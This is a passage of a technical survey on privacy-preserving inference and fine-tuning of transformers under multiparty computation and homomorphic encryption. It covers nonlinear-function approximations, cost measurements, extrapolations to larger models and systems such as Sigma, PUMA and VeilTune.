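Here t is the number of times the parties repeat a formula to improve an approximate answer. To compute ReLU, they compare x with zero and multiply x by the resulting bit, which takes eight rounds and 464 bytes of traffic for an eight-byte number. A layer can apply ReLU to a million numbers in the same eight rounds, but with a million times the traffic. Function secret sharing replaces the seven rounds of a comparison with a single opening, but it needs the large single-use keys described earlier.

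### GELU, softmax and LayerNorm

The smoother functions in a transformer are harder to compute under MPC than ReLU. GELU, for example, is (x/2)·(1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. CrypTen approximates erf with a long polynomial, which takes many multiplications and converges slowly. *SecFormer* instead divides the curve into three pieces: −1 for inputs below −1.7, 1 for inputs above 1.7, and a sum of seven sine waves in between. The parties use comparisons to select the right piece without learning which it is. As with any branch under MPC, they must therefore evaluate the middle piece for every input.

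Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Programs first subtract the largest score from every score so that the exponentials don't become too large. To find the largest of 128 scores, the parties compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat this for seven stages in all. The comparisons alone take 49 rounds of communication.

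CrypTen approximates the exponential eˣ as (1 + x/256)²⁵⁶. The divisor, 256, is public, and raising the result to the power 256 takes eight squarings, which account for the eight rounds in the table. For x = −1, the formula gives 0.3672, and the true value is 0.3679.

The parties then need the reciprocal of the sum, x. They start from a guess y for 1/x and repeatedly replace y with y(2 − xy). If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next values are 0.24, 0.2496 and 0.249999. Each repetition takes two multiplications, one after the other. The method works only if the first guess is between 0 and 2/x, and since the parties can't see x, CrypTen computes the guess with another exponential.

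*SelectFormer* (2023) reports that softmax took 142 rounds in one transformer layer and accounted for 81.9% of the layer's traffic. Twelve such layers would need 1,704 rounds for softmax alone, or 68 seconds of waiting at a delay of 40 milliseconds per round.

For each token, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the activations and divides by a measure of their spread. The average is easy to compute because the parties only add numbers and multiply by a public constant. The division requires an inverse square root, which takes many rounds of communication. Each token needs only one inverse square root, so LayerNorm sends little data, but the rounds make it slow.

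### Why the usual costs are reversed

In ordinary computation, matrix products take most of the time. A 128-token query to BERT-Base needs about 11 billion multiplications for them, compared with the seven million GELUs and exponentials counted earlier. That is about 1,600 multiplications for each nonlinear operation. Under MPC, the rarer operations dominate. *SecFormer* gives this breakdown for BERT-Base with 512 tokens, run in CrypTen on servers with a very fast connection:

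| Part of the network | Time (seconds) | Data sent (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 37.3 | 50.3 |
| GELU | 16.5 | 28.7 |
| LayerNorm | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| Everything else, mainly matrix products | 9.4 | 3.5 |

Softmax and GELU account for 77% of the time and 95% of the data sent. In a similar measurement with the same software, *MPCFormer* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) found that communication took 79% of the time. It recorded 50.3 GB for softmax, the same as *SecFormer*, but only 14.8 GB for GELU, about half of *SecFormer*'s figure, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Das and colleagues found the same reversal across the field, and say it explains why researchers have focused more on approximating nonlinear functions than on redesigning the core protocols.

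Faster nonlinear protocols have since increased the share of running time spent on matrix products again. Tang and colleagues found that linear layers, which consist of matrix products and convolutions, took 36% to 52% of online time in three networks. These layers also accounted for 68% to 85% of the power drawn by the graphics processors, which mostly wait for messages during the nonlinear steps. The highest share of time, 52%, was for BERT-Large, a 24-layer version of BERT in which the team had already replaced some nonlinear functions with faster ones. With a recent three-party protocol, that share rose to 73%.

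### How much of the cost is arithmetic?

Knott and colleagues separated the overhead of arithmetic from that of network communication by running the protocol with only one party. The software still uses fixed-point numbers and approximates the nonlinear functions, but it sends no messages. This setup protects no data and is useful only for measurement.

In *Federated Inference* (March 2026), Seo, Catak and colleagues timed six small networks on a laptop, both in CrypTen and in ordinary PyTorch, the software that CrypTen imitates. The networks had between 0.8 and 4.6 million weights. For one image, the smallest convolutional network took 0.5 milliseconds in PyTorch and 94 milliseconds in CrypTen. Seo and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 50 to 200 times, but some of their measurements are higher. One network took 0.6 milliseconds in PyTorch and 221 in CrypTen, nearly 370 times as long.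 These ratios are imprecise because the PyTorch times are so short.

Even with a perfect network connection, these computations would therefore be about a hundred times slower than normal. This figure is for one framework on a laptop CPU, and other software or hardware could have a lower overhead.

On the laptop, the same small network took 466 milliseconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five. Seo and colleagues attribute the increase to the protocol, which does more arithmetic as parties are added. All five parties shared one eight-core machine, so competition for its processor could also have contributed.

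The team then rented three machines and ran LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s. It took 0.31 seconds when all three were in one Stockholm data centre zone, and 73 seconds when they were split between Stockholm and Seoul. The longer distance raised the round-trip delay from 0.2 to about 250 milliseconds and cut bandwidth from 4.9 gigabits per second to about 120 megabits. Even eliminating the time spent on arithmetic would barely have shortened the Stockholm-Seoul run.

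### Changing the network to suit the protocol

Engineers can replace GELU and softmax with functions that MPC can compute quickly, instead of computing them accurately. The fastest nonlinear function is a square, which takes one round. Li and colleagues replaced GELU with the quadratic 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which roughly matches GELU near zero but is far off elsewhere: at x = −10 it gives 10.5, while GELU gives almost exactly 0. In softmax, they replaced each exponential with (x + c)², where c is a constant. This removes the exponentials and the search for the largest score, but not the division. The resulting proportions can be very different from those softmax gives. With scores of 1 and 3, softmax gives 12% and 88%, while the substitute with c = 5 gives 36% and 64%.

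A trained network stops working properly after such changes, so Li and colleagues retrained it by distillation, in which the altered network learns to reproduce the original's intermediate values as well as its final answers. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the altered BERT-Base ran 5.3 times faster, and its accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.9%, compared with 87.3% without distillation. On GLUE, a set of varied language tasks, it ran 2.2 times faster and the average score fell from 82.8 to 80.3. The speedup was smaller partly because these inputs were shorter, and the work in softmax grows with the square of the input length.

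The method is less reliable on larger networks. When *SecFormer* tested both quadratics on BERT-Large, the model's average on five GLUE tasks fell from 82.1 to 56.1 even after distillation, and it scored zero on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Li and colleagues had avoided this drop by using a ReLU-based substitute for softmax in BERT-Large, which brings back the slow comparisons. *SecFormer*'s own design keeps an accurate GELU and replaces only softmax with the quadratic version. With this design, the average was 80.8, and the system was still 3.6 times faster than one that computed both functions accurately. All of these tests used BERT on classification tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would write after the same treatment.

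Jitkrittum and colleagues used cosine in place of ReLU. If two parties hold shares x₁ and x₂, each computes the cosine and sine of its own share locally. They then combine the results using the formula cos(x₁ + x₂) = cos x₁·cos x₂ − sin x₁·sin x₂, which takes two multiplications. The whole operation takes two rounds. Jitkrittum and colleagues also replaced each weight matrix with a fixed public matrix multiplied by a secret diagonal one, whose only non-zero entries lie on the diagonal. A layer 4,096 numbers wide then has 4,096 secret weights instead of 16.8 million. They report that these networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on several public data sets. The method was designed for networks made up mostly of fully connected layers, so the result is hard to extend to transformers.

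Another option is to use fewer nonlinear operations. Removing half of the ReLUs in a layer halves the layer's ReLU traffic but saves no rounds, because the remaining ReLUs still need all eight rounds. Rounds are saved only by removing all the ReLUs between two layers. But a network with no nonlinear operations is equivalent to a single matrix product and can learn very little. For images, Knott and colleagues suggest replacing transformers with simpler networks that have no attention, and therefore no softmax inside their layers, but they did not test this.

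Lower precision can also help. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (Jandali, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the group's own work, describes two systems that use it. XONN restricts weights and activations to −1 and 1, so multiplication becomes a logical operation that adds almost no work to a garbled circuit. It ran up to seven times faster than Gazelle, one of the systems from 2018. COINN uses numbers of a few bits and ran 4.7 to 14.4 times faster than the best earlier work. Jandali and colleagues say only that XONN's accuracy remained acceptable. They report that COINN was up to 4.7% more accurate than earlier networks adapted for MPC, which is an easier comparison than one with the original networks.

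Matrix products can also be made smaller. Tang and colleagues use low-rank decomposition, which replaces a weight matrix W with the product of two thinner matrices. If W is 4096 × 4096 and the thinner matrices are 4096 × 1024 and 1024 × 4096, the number of multiplications per token halves. But the second product adds one round for its multiplication and another for its truncation. In BERT, these extra rounds reduced the saving from about 11% of the running time to 7%.

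Two changes recovered some of the loss. The parties skip the first truncation and remove twice as many bits after the second product, which takes no more work than an ordinary truncation. They also send the masked weights for the second product while computing the first, since the weights don't depend on the query. With a delay of 35 milliseconds, the complete method made BERT-Large 22% faster in CrypTen and 33% faster with the three-party protocol. It also cut the triples needed for BERT-Large's linear layers by 55%.

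Tang and colleagues report that accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point, but they measured this against networks that were already low-rank. For BERT-Large, the low-rank decomposition had already reduced accuracy from 96% by more than ten points. Earlier work on unprotected networks recovered such losses by retraining, which Tang and colleagues did not do.

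## How large a model has been run under MPC, and how slowly?

By July 2026, the largest ordinary language model that researchers had run under conventional MPC protection had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. In that 2024 experiment, two parties took 38 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and predict the next token. Generating and delivering the keys took an additional six minutes or more.

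Researchers began with networks that had only thousands of parameters. *Sigma* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) places SecureML, DeepSecure and Gazelle, the systems known in 2018, in this group. Image networks with millions of parameters followed, and then BERT, with hundreds of millions. Image networks now run fairly quickly under MPC. Orca, a system from 2024, classifies a picture with VGG-16 in half a second, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for ordinary software.

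Iron (2022) was an early system for transformers. One party has the weights and the other has the input, and they use HE for the matrix products and MPC for the nonlinear steps. Its largest network was BERT-Large, with 0.34 billion parameters. *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts Iron's traffic at 76.5 GB for one 128-token query to BERT-Base, a model a third the size of BERT-Large. A connection of one gigabit per second needs about ten minutes just to carry that much data.

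### Three ways to run seven billion parameters

A language model processes the prompt, predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Ordinary software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so after the prompt, the network processes only the newest token at each step.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) report in *PUMA* that, to their knowledge, they were the first to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B under MPC. PUMA splits every secret x into three shares, x = x₀ + x₁ + x₂, and gives each of three servers two of them. The product of two secrets x and y has nine terms, such as x₀·y₁, and for every term some server holds both factors, so the servers need no Beaver triples. Each server computes three of the terms, masks their sum with a random number and sends the result to a neighbour. The client's prompt and the owner's weights stay hidden as long as the servers are semi-honest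 and no two of them collude, since any two together hold all three shares.

The team used three large cloud machines with a connection of 20 gigabits per second and a round-trip delay of 0.1 milliseconds. With an eight-token prompt, the first new token took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic. The second took another 164 seconds and 2.1 GB. The output matched that of ordinary software token for token. The software for packing data into messages also needed changes, because standard libraries could not handle blocks larger than 2 GB.

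A four-token prompt needed half as much traffic as an eight-token one, or about 0.22 GB per token. After the eight-token prompt, generating the second new token took roughly nine times that amount. Apparently the servers ran all nine tokens through the network again instead of storing the earlier results, in which case each new token would need more traffic than the last.

Sigma, Gupta and colleagues' system, uses function secret sharing. One party has the weights, the other has the prompt, and a dealer gives both of them keys. The parties must be semi-honest. Much of Sigma's speed comes from small lookup tables. For example, GELU nearly equals ReLU except near zero, so the parties compute ReLU and subtract a correction, which they look up in a 256-entry table without learning which entry they used.

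The two machines had one graphics processor each and a local connection of 9.4 gigabits per second. They ran a 128-token prompt through Llama2-7B in 23 seconds with 12.1 GB of traffic, and through Llama2-13B in 38 seconds with 18.9 GB. On a next-word prediction test, Llama2-13B was right 72.99% of the time under MPC and 73.14% of the time without it.

These times cover only the online phase. Each query to the 13-billion-parameter model also uses up 419 GB of keys, which the dealer takes 41 seconds to generate and 357 seconds to send. A connection used only for keys could deliver enough for about 240 queries a day. On a slower connection (305 megabits per second with a 60-millisecond delay), the online phase alone took 8.3 minutes, and sending the keys would take about three hours.

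Gupta and colleagues report that a seven-billion-parameter model took 27 seconds under MPC and 0.37 seconds in PyTorch, a 73-fold slowdown. The slowdown is roughly 700-fold if the time to generate and send the keys is included.

BumbleBee needs no dealer or third server. One party has the model and the other has the input, both are semi-honest, and neither learns the other's data. Like Iron, it uses HE for matrix products, but it sends far less data. In earlier systems of this kind, each encrypted result contained a long list of numbers, and the recipient needed only a few of them. Lu and colleagues set the unneeded numbers to zero while the list is still encrypted, then merge many such lists into one, which reduces the traffic for matrix products by 80 to 90%. BumbleBee uses oblivious transfer for the nonlinear steps.

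BumbleBee ran LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors at about eight minutes per token, and Das and colleagues give the traffic as 5.6 GB. For BERT-Base, on a connection of one gigabit per second, Lu and colleagues report 6.4 GB of traffic for BumbleBee, a twelfth of Iron's, and 34.4 GB for Sigma. Gupta and colleagues report 0.99 GB for Sigma because they count the keys separately, and these add 16.8 GB for each party.

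A customer can't adopt any of these systems alone, because the provider has to share its weights or run its side of the protocol. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines 50 defences for commercial language models and finds the same limitation in every cryptographic or hardware method that protects customers from the provider.

### One comparable pair in 1,891

The headline times for a seven-billion-parameter model are 23 seconds for Sigma, 200 for PUMA and about 480 for BumbleBee, but they were measured under different conditions. Sigma needs a dealer, its time excludes the keys, it ran on graphics processors, and its prompt was 16 times as long as PUMA's. In an October 2026 study of 62 private transformer systems, Das and colleagues examined how often the published figures allow a fair comparison.

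They filled in a standard record for each system by hand. It covers the model and task, what the system hides and from whom, how closely it reproduces the original network, what the reported cost includes, and which earlier system its developers compared it with. The 62 systems form 1,891 pairs. Each pair went through eight tests, which check whether the two systems match in:

- what they keep private
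- the parties and how far they trust each other
- the type of model and task
- fidelity to the original network
- the phases included in the cost
- whether the cost is an average over a batch of queries
- the network connection
- the completeness of the reported figures

A pair is incomparable if it fails any test, and undecided if it fails none but some information is missing. For example, researchers often compare BOLT and BumbleBee, which are both two-party hybrids of HE and MPC. The pair passes six tests, but the other two remain open because BOLT does not state whether its cost is a batch average, and BumbleBee gives the number of rounds only for separate components.

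Of the 1,891 pairs, 1,798 failed, 92 were undecided and one passed. The pair that passed was NEXUS and Euston, two systems based on homomorphic encryption. It passed because Euston's developers had rebuilt NEXUS and run it on the same benchmark as Euston. Even so, the two teams disagree about whether the running time should include work done on the user's device.

The result is less damning than it sounds, partly because only 395 pairs have compatible models and tasks. The test of parties and trust ruled out 1,422 pairs, and many of those systems differ by design. A hospital that has found a trustworthy dealer needs a different protocol from one that hasn't, however carefully the developers report their results. Missing information matters less, since only 93 pairs would be comparable even if every unknown counted as a match.

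Some of the labels are also uncertain. Das and colleagues checked them by having a language model fill in the records again from the papers alone. The model agreed with the human label for the set-up of the parties in 63% of papers and with the label for fidelity in 74%. These labels are used in the two tests that rule out the most pairs. The team went back to the papers for every disagreement and corrected 40 of 992 entries. A few remaining errors could change the count of one, but would hardly make it possible to rank the 62 systems.

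The study also examines why each system was faster than its predecessors. Better protocols contributed in 49 of the 62 cases, but always alongside some other change, such as a simpler network, different hardware or a narrower definition of running time. A tenfold speedup in a paper therefore doesn't mean that the cryptography became ten times faster.

### No larger dense model since 2024

Das and colleagues find that the largest dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) run under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron) to 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (Sigma). It had not grown further by July 2026, when they stopped collecting papers. Later systems ran dense models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and FuseFSS, a newer system built on function secret sharing, did not pass 13 billion. The record combines systems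 with different assumptions, since Iron needs only two parties, PUMA needs three and Sigma needs a dealer. The record would be lower under any single set of assumptions.

Researchers have meanwhile made smaller models faster and safer to run. *Nimbus* (2024) describes a two-party system that runs BERT-Base 2.7 to 5.9 times faster than BumbleBee, with 60% less traffic. Only four of the 62 systems clearly withstand malicious parties. One is Mosformer, a three-party system by Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025). On BERT and GPT-2, its online phase is at least as fast as that of several systems that are secure only against semi-honest parties.

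Two systems have gone beyond 13 billion parameters by relaxing a condition. CryptoMoE runs a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The model has 16.4 billion parameters but uses about 2.8 billion for any one token. This design suits MPC less well than ordinary computing because the choice of experts depends on the token, so the parties must hide it. Running every expert for every token would hide the choice, but it would also lose the saving in computation. CryptoMoE instead balances how many tokens go to each expert.

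FLUTE reaches 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the transformer. Das and colleagues leave it out of the main series because its guarantee is weaker. FLUTE is no evidence that running a 70-billion-parameter model is feasible when the whole prompt and all the weights must be hidden.

Weaker security guarantees can also make MPC faster. *PermLLM* (2024) claims in its title to run a large language model "within 3 seconds" over a wide-area network; the model is ChatGLM-6B, which has six billion parameters. The system randomly shuffles the intermediate values and reveals them to one party, which can then apply nonlinear functions such as GELU and softmax without encryption. Das and colleagues cite later work in which attackers recovered a model's weights from systems that rely on shuffling, so three seconds is not a fair measure of how fast MPC with standard security can run.

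### Extrapolating to 70 and 405 billion parameters

No one in the study had run a fully protected model with 70 billion parameters, so Das and colleagues estimated the cost from smaller ones. They assumed that cost is proportional to P^β, where P is the number of parameters and β is a constant for each kind of cost. For Sigma, they could fit β to measurements of several models with 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, which gave 0.72 for key size. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters multiplies P by 5.4 and key size by 5.4^0.72, or about 3.4, so the keys grow from 419 GB to an estimated 1.4 TB.

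The table gives their estimates for one pass through the network, which produces one token. **The last two columns are extrapolations, not measurements.**

| System | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 70 billion (extrapolated) | 405 billion (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma: two parties and a dealer, online phase only | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| Sigma: keys for each query | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
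| PUMA: three parties | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee: two parties, MPC with HE | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS: HE only, average over 32 queries | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS: HE only, single query | about 28 min (calculated) | 4 h | 23 h |

Ordinary software produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds, so Das and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. Gupta and colleagues give a figure of only 73 times for seven billion parameters, partly because they timed the whole 128-token prompt both with and without MPC. Das and colleagues compare a private pass with the time that ordinary software needs for one more token.

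The study identifies two limits that faster processors would not remove. The first is preprocessing in systems like Sigma. On Sigma's 9.4 gigabit-per-second connection, 1.4 TB of keys would take about 20 minutes to arrive, ten times as long as the online phase. The keys would also exceed the 1 TB of memory in each of Sigma's machines. The parties could fetch keys overnight, but every query needs a new set, and such a connection could deliver only about 70 sets a day. PUMA and BumbleBee avoid this problem because they don't use FSS keys.

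The second limit is bandwidth. At 70 billion parameters, the three MPC systems would send between 18 and 58 GB for each token. At 100 megabits per second, this would take between 24 and 77 minutes, not counting computation or waiting.

But 100 megabits per second is slow for servers, close to the bandwidth between Stockholm and Seoul in the LeNet test described earlier. At 10 gigabits per second, the same data would take 14 to 46 seconds. Bandwidth therefore matters most when the parties are far apart or when one of them is a customer with an ordinary internet connection. Two companies with servers in the same data centre would mainly face the other overheads.

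### How reliable are the projections?

The Sigma estimates have the best support. Das and colleagues fitted the curves to only the three smaller models and predicted the time, traffic and key size for 13 billion parameters to within 8%. But a 70-billion-parameter model is about five times the size of the largest they could check, and a 405-billion-parameter model is about 31 times the size. They warn that resource use could jump if, for example, a model no longer fits in memory.

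The other rows each start from a single measurement and an assumed β. For PUMA, time and traffic are assumed to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For BumbleBee, traffic is assumed to grow only with the square root. If PUMA's traffic also grew with the square root, it would be about 6.5 GB at 70 billion parameters instead of 21 GB. Dong and colleagues' measurements suggest that assuming proportional growth is too pessimistic. GPT2-Large has about six times as many parameters as GPT2-Base, but it needed only 3.2 times the traffic and 3.5 times the time.

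The estimate in BumbleBee's row may be too high because it starts from 832 seconds, or almost 14 minutes, while Lu and colleagues give about eight minutes in their published paper. Starting from eight minutes would reduce the estimate for 70 billion parameters from 2.3 hours to about 1.3.

"One token" also means different things in different rows. Sigma's figures are for processing a 128-token prompt, and PUMA's are for generating one token after an eight-token prompt. A system that stored its earlier results could produce later tokens with less work than either row shows.

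Longer prompts would increase both the running time and the traffic. When Gupta and colleagues ran the small model GPT-2, lengthening the prompt from 128 to 1,024 tokens raised the time from 1.5 to 21 seconds and the traffic from 0.8 to 16 GB. Traffic grew almost 20-fold for a prompt eight times longer, mainly because of softmax. Many everyday uses of language models, such as summarising a report, involve thousands of tokens.

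Accounting for these objections would change individual figures by a factor of two or three, or more for long prompts, but all of the MPC systems would still be far slower than an ordinary chatbot.

The HE rows need a larger correction. NEXUS averaged 52 seconds per query when it processed 32 queries together on four A100 GPUs. The single-query figure of 28 minutes is 32 times that average, which assumes that one query takes as long as a full batch.

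Two systems published after the study's cut-off are much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a 128-token input through all 32 layers of the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B on one H100, a newer graphics processor. Its system, Themis, was 4.5 times faster than an earlier one that took 1,652 seconds, so it took about six minutes.

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Its software automatically divides the encrypted computation among the processors. On four A100s, as in the NEXUS measurement, it took 59 seconds, about 1/28 of the study's figure for a single query. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the study assumes for NEXUS, a 70-billion-parameter model would take under nine minutes on four A100s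 instead of four hours. This is also an extrapolation, and it ignores whether the model would fit in memory.

The times from You and colleagues cover processing the prompt, not writing a long answer. They still seriously challenge MPC, because HE needs only one server and no dealer. One server with a single H100 takes about a minute and a half for a prompt of this length. Sigma takes 23 seconds online, after almost four minutes generating and delivering the keys, but it uses older graphics processors and a slightly smaller model.

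## What does it cost to train a network under MPC?

The networks that researchers have trained under MPC are far smaller than the ones they have run. They have trained small image classifiers from scratch, and in 2026 they adapted a language model about the size of BERT-Large to a new task using 32 example sentences. This took two and a half hours and 3.9 terabytes (TB) of traffic for each party. An earlier estimate for training all of the model's weights on the same task was almost 66 hours.

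### What training adds to inference

Each training step starts with a forward pass, which is the same work as inference. The backward pass then needs the derivative of every nonlinear function. It also needs two more matrix products for most of those in the forward pass, one to pass the gradient to the previous layer and one to find the gradient of the weights. *SecP-Tuning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports timings in CrypTen for a step of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, on 512 tokens. The forward pass took 216 seconds and 260 GB, and the backward pass took 555 seconds and 691 GB.

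In training, the parties must also mask and open the weights again at every step, because each step changes them. In inference, they can open the masked weights once and reuse them.

The update adds more work. Engineers seldom train transformers with the simple rule w − ηg. They usually use an optimiser called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out a correction for the early steps, a typical version is:

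m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
w ← w − η·m/√(v + ε²)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. At every step, each trained weight needs an inverse square root, which is one of the slowest basic operations under MPC.

The numbers in these formulas don't fit fixed-point encoding well. With 16 bits for the fraction, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.000015. A gradient of 0.001 adds 0.001 × 0.001², or a billionth, to v, and the parties store zero. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the values of v were below this limit during fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, and so was ε². The update then divides by something close to zero and can become arbitrarily large. Other values are too big for CrypTen's inverse square root, which is accurate only between about 0.1 and 100, while some of the variances in LayerNorm exceed 100.

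An inaccurate result during inference spoils one answer, but during training it enters the optimizer's running averages, m and v, and distorts every later step. The truncation failures described earlier are rare for any one number, but they become common in training because each step truncates millions of numbers and a run has hundreds or thousands of steps.

### Image networks from SecureML to Orca

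Mohassel and Zhang (2017) describe SecureML as the first privacy-preserving system for training neural networks. Its two servers multiply matrices on shares and switch to garbled circuits for ReLU. Mohassel and Zhang also replaced the exponentials in softmax with ReLU. Their small, fully connected network learned to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST images with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for ordinary software with a true softmax.

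They also ran into the problem that had ruined Dahl's three-layer network. In logistic regression on the same digits, replacing the S-shaped logistic function with a fifth-degree polynomial cut accuracy from 98.6% to 84.6%, because polynomials grow without limit away from zero. A function made of three straight pieces, flat at 0 and at 1, brought accuracy back to 98.6%.

Few others were working on this at the time. *QUOTIENT* (2019), a paper on another two-party training system, names only SecureML and the three-party system ABY3 as earlier work on training deep networks on encrypted data. This supports the 2018 survey's remark, at least for training. Even in 2021, *Secure Quantized Training for Deep Learning* describes several of the best-known systems as implementing training "at least in parts".

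One of these was Falcon (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020). It uses three servers, of which at most one may be dishonest, and can detect a malicious one. Wagh and colleagues tested six networks with between 118,000 and 138 million parameters on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of a large photograph collection). Falcon trained up to 70 times faster than SecureML.

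The three smallest networks took between 3 and 40 hours to train. For the larger ones, Wagh and colleagues timed a single step and extrapolated, estimating that training would take between a few weeks and hundreds of weeks. They point out that large networks can take weeks to train even without encryption, but a hundred weeks is nearly two years. Falcon can therefore perform every operation needed to train a network with 138 million parameters, but no one had completed the training. Its servers also learn a little more than they should, because dividing by a secret number shows them which two powers of two it lies between.

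Later systems, such as Piranha and Orca (2024), moved this work to graphics processors. Orca uses function secret sharing for both training and inference, but it too is for image networks. For large networks, Wagh and colleagues had suggested a less demanding approach called fine-tuning, which starts with an already trained public network and uses the private data only to adapt it. Recent work on language models has taken this approach.

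### Fine-tuning without back-propagation

SecP-Tuning avoids the backward pass altogether. It leaves the model's weights alone and learns a prompt, a set of 50 artificial tokens placed in front of every input. Each of these tokens is a list of 1,024 numbers that need not correspond to any real word. Two servers that must not collude hold shares of the model, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The data owner puts a candidate prompt in front of its private examples and sends shares of the result to the servers.
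2. The servers run the model under MPC and return shares of its outputs.
3. The owner combines the shares, compares the outputs with the correct labels and computes the loss in ordinary software.
4. After testing 20 candidates, the owner uses an evolutionary search method, CMA-ES, to generate 20 new ones near those that did best.

The search needs only the losses, not gradients. It works poorly with too many unknowns, so the owner searches over 500 numbers and expands them into the 51,200 numbers of the prompt with a fixed random matrix. CMA-ES requires sorting candidates and decomposing matrices, which would be very slow under MPC, but the owner does all this on its own machine, and the servers never see the prompt.

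Luo and colleagues also replaced softmax attention with an approximation built from cosines, which scales linearly with input length instead of quadratically. A dealer prepares shares of a random number t, sin t and cos t, and the parties open x + t. They then compute cos x = cos(x + t)·cos t + sin(x + t)·sin t locally, because one factor in each product is public. This takes one round, whereas the method of Jitkrittum and colleagues takes two. On 512 tokens, the new attention reduced a forward pass from 174 seconds and 205 GB to 54 seconds and 57 GB.

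Luo and colleagues report that their method is 12 times faster than full fine-tuning and sends 17 times less data, but these figures compare single steps on 512 tokens. For a whole run on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, the time fell from 65.9 to 8.8 hours (7.5 times) and the traffic from 67.4 to 14.2 TB (4.7 times). These gains are smaller because the search needs up to 8,000 evaluations of the model and the sentences are too short to benefit much from the new attention mechanism.

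Learning a prompt saves nothing if the parties still use gradients. Gradient-based prompt tuning took 86 hours and 149 TB, more than full fine-tuning, because the backward pass must still go through the whole network and the prompt makes every input longer.

With 16 training examples per class, SecP-Tuning was more accurate than full fine-tuning on SST-2 (88.1% against 85.4%), but less accurate on Yelp reviews (85.2% against 91.8%) and AG News topics (81.3% against 86.4%).

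### Back-propagation entirely under MPC

Xie and colleagues consider VeilTune the first system to fine-tune a pretrained language model with back-propagation entirely under MPC. Luo and colleagues had timed such training at 65.9 hours as a baseline, but with CrypTen's general-purpose functions. When Xie and colleagues used those functions in their own training step, the error in the gradient was hundreds of millions of times larger than the gradient itself. The baseline therefore measures how long the operations take, but the model probably would not have learned anything.

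VeilTune trains a type of adapter called LoRA. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the layer computes hW + hAB instead of hW, where h is the layer's input and A and B are thin matrices. W is 1024 × 1024, A is 1024 × 4 and B is 4 × 1024, so the parties train 8,192 numbers instead of about a million. Xie and colleagues put adapters on two matrices in each of the last eight layers, for a total of 131,072 trained numbers.

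A data owner has the labelled examples, and a service provider owns the adapter. Only the provider receives the trained version. The provider may already have improved the adapter on its own data, so it doesn't want the data owner to copy it.

Xie and colleagues show that earlier designs make an adapter easy to copy. In SAP, the data owner sees some of the network's intermediate values. Using those values from a single step with 32 examples, the researchers built a copy that gave the same answer as the real adapter on 99.2% of SST-2 test sentences. They also tested a variant of SecP-Tuning in which the secret was an adapter and the data owner saw only the outputs. By adding 512 public sentences to each batch, the owner could build a copy that agreed with the real adapter 94.3% of the time. But a model trained only on the owner's 32 examples already agreed 88.1% of the time, so the outputs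 added only about six points. In SecP-Tuning's original design, the trained prompt belongs to the data owner anyway. The attack is a serious objection for a provider with a valuable adapter but matters less for other customers.

The original model weights are public, so the data owner runs the first 16 layers alone in ordinary software. The parties run only the last eight under MPC. Each party can multiply by the public weights without communicating with the others, which removes most of the traffic for matrix products.

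Ordinary software pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest. Xie and colleagues instead pack the real tokens into one long sequence for GELU, LayerNorm and the matrix products, and split it up again for attention, where tokens from different texts must not mix. The model classifies a sentence by filling in a blank added at the end ("It was ..."), so the parties compute most of the last layer only for the blank. Packing reduced the traffic per step, excluding the update, from 42.0 to 22.6 GB. However, both parties learn the length of every example. If the lengths are sensitive, the parties can pad all the texts to a fixed length, but they lose much of the saving.

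To keep the inverse square root accurate in training, the parties write the secret v as u × 2ᵉ, with u between ½ and 1. For example, if v is 0.003, u is 0.768 and e is −8. The parties find e by comparing v with 41 public powers of two at once. Unlike Falcon's servers, they keep the result in shared form. A short formula that only has to work between ½ and 1 gives 1/√0.768 ≈ 1.141. Multiplying by 2⁴ gives 18.26, which is 1/√0.003. The method works for any v from 0.0001 to 10 million.

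The parties approximate GELU with a polynomial between −4 and 4 and with ReLU elsewhere. They choose between the two with comparisons on shares shortened to 32 bits, which reduces the traffic per comparison from 432 bytes to 192. A slightly wrong decision near zero or near the boundary does little harm. The forward pass also produces the derivatives, so the backward pass consists only of multiplications. The backward pass needs about a seventh as much traffic as the forward pass, compared with more than twice as much in full fine-tuning.

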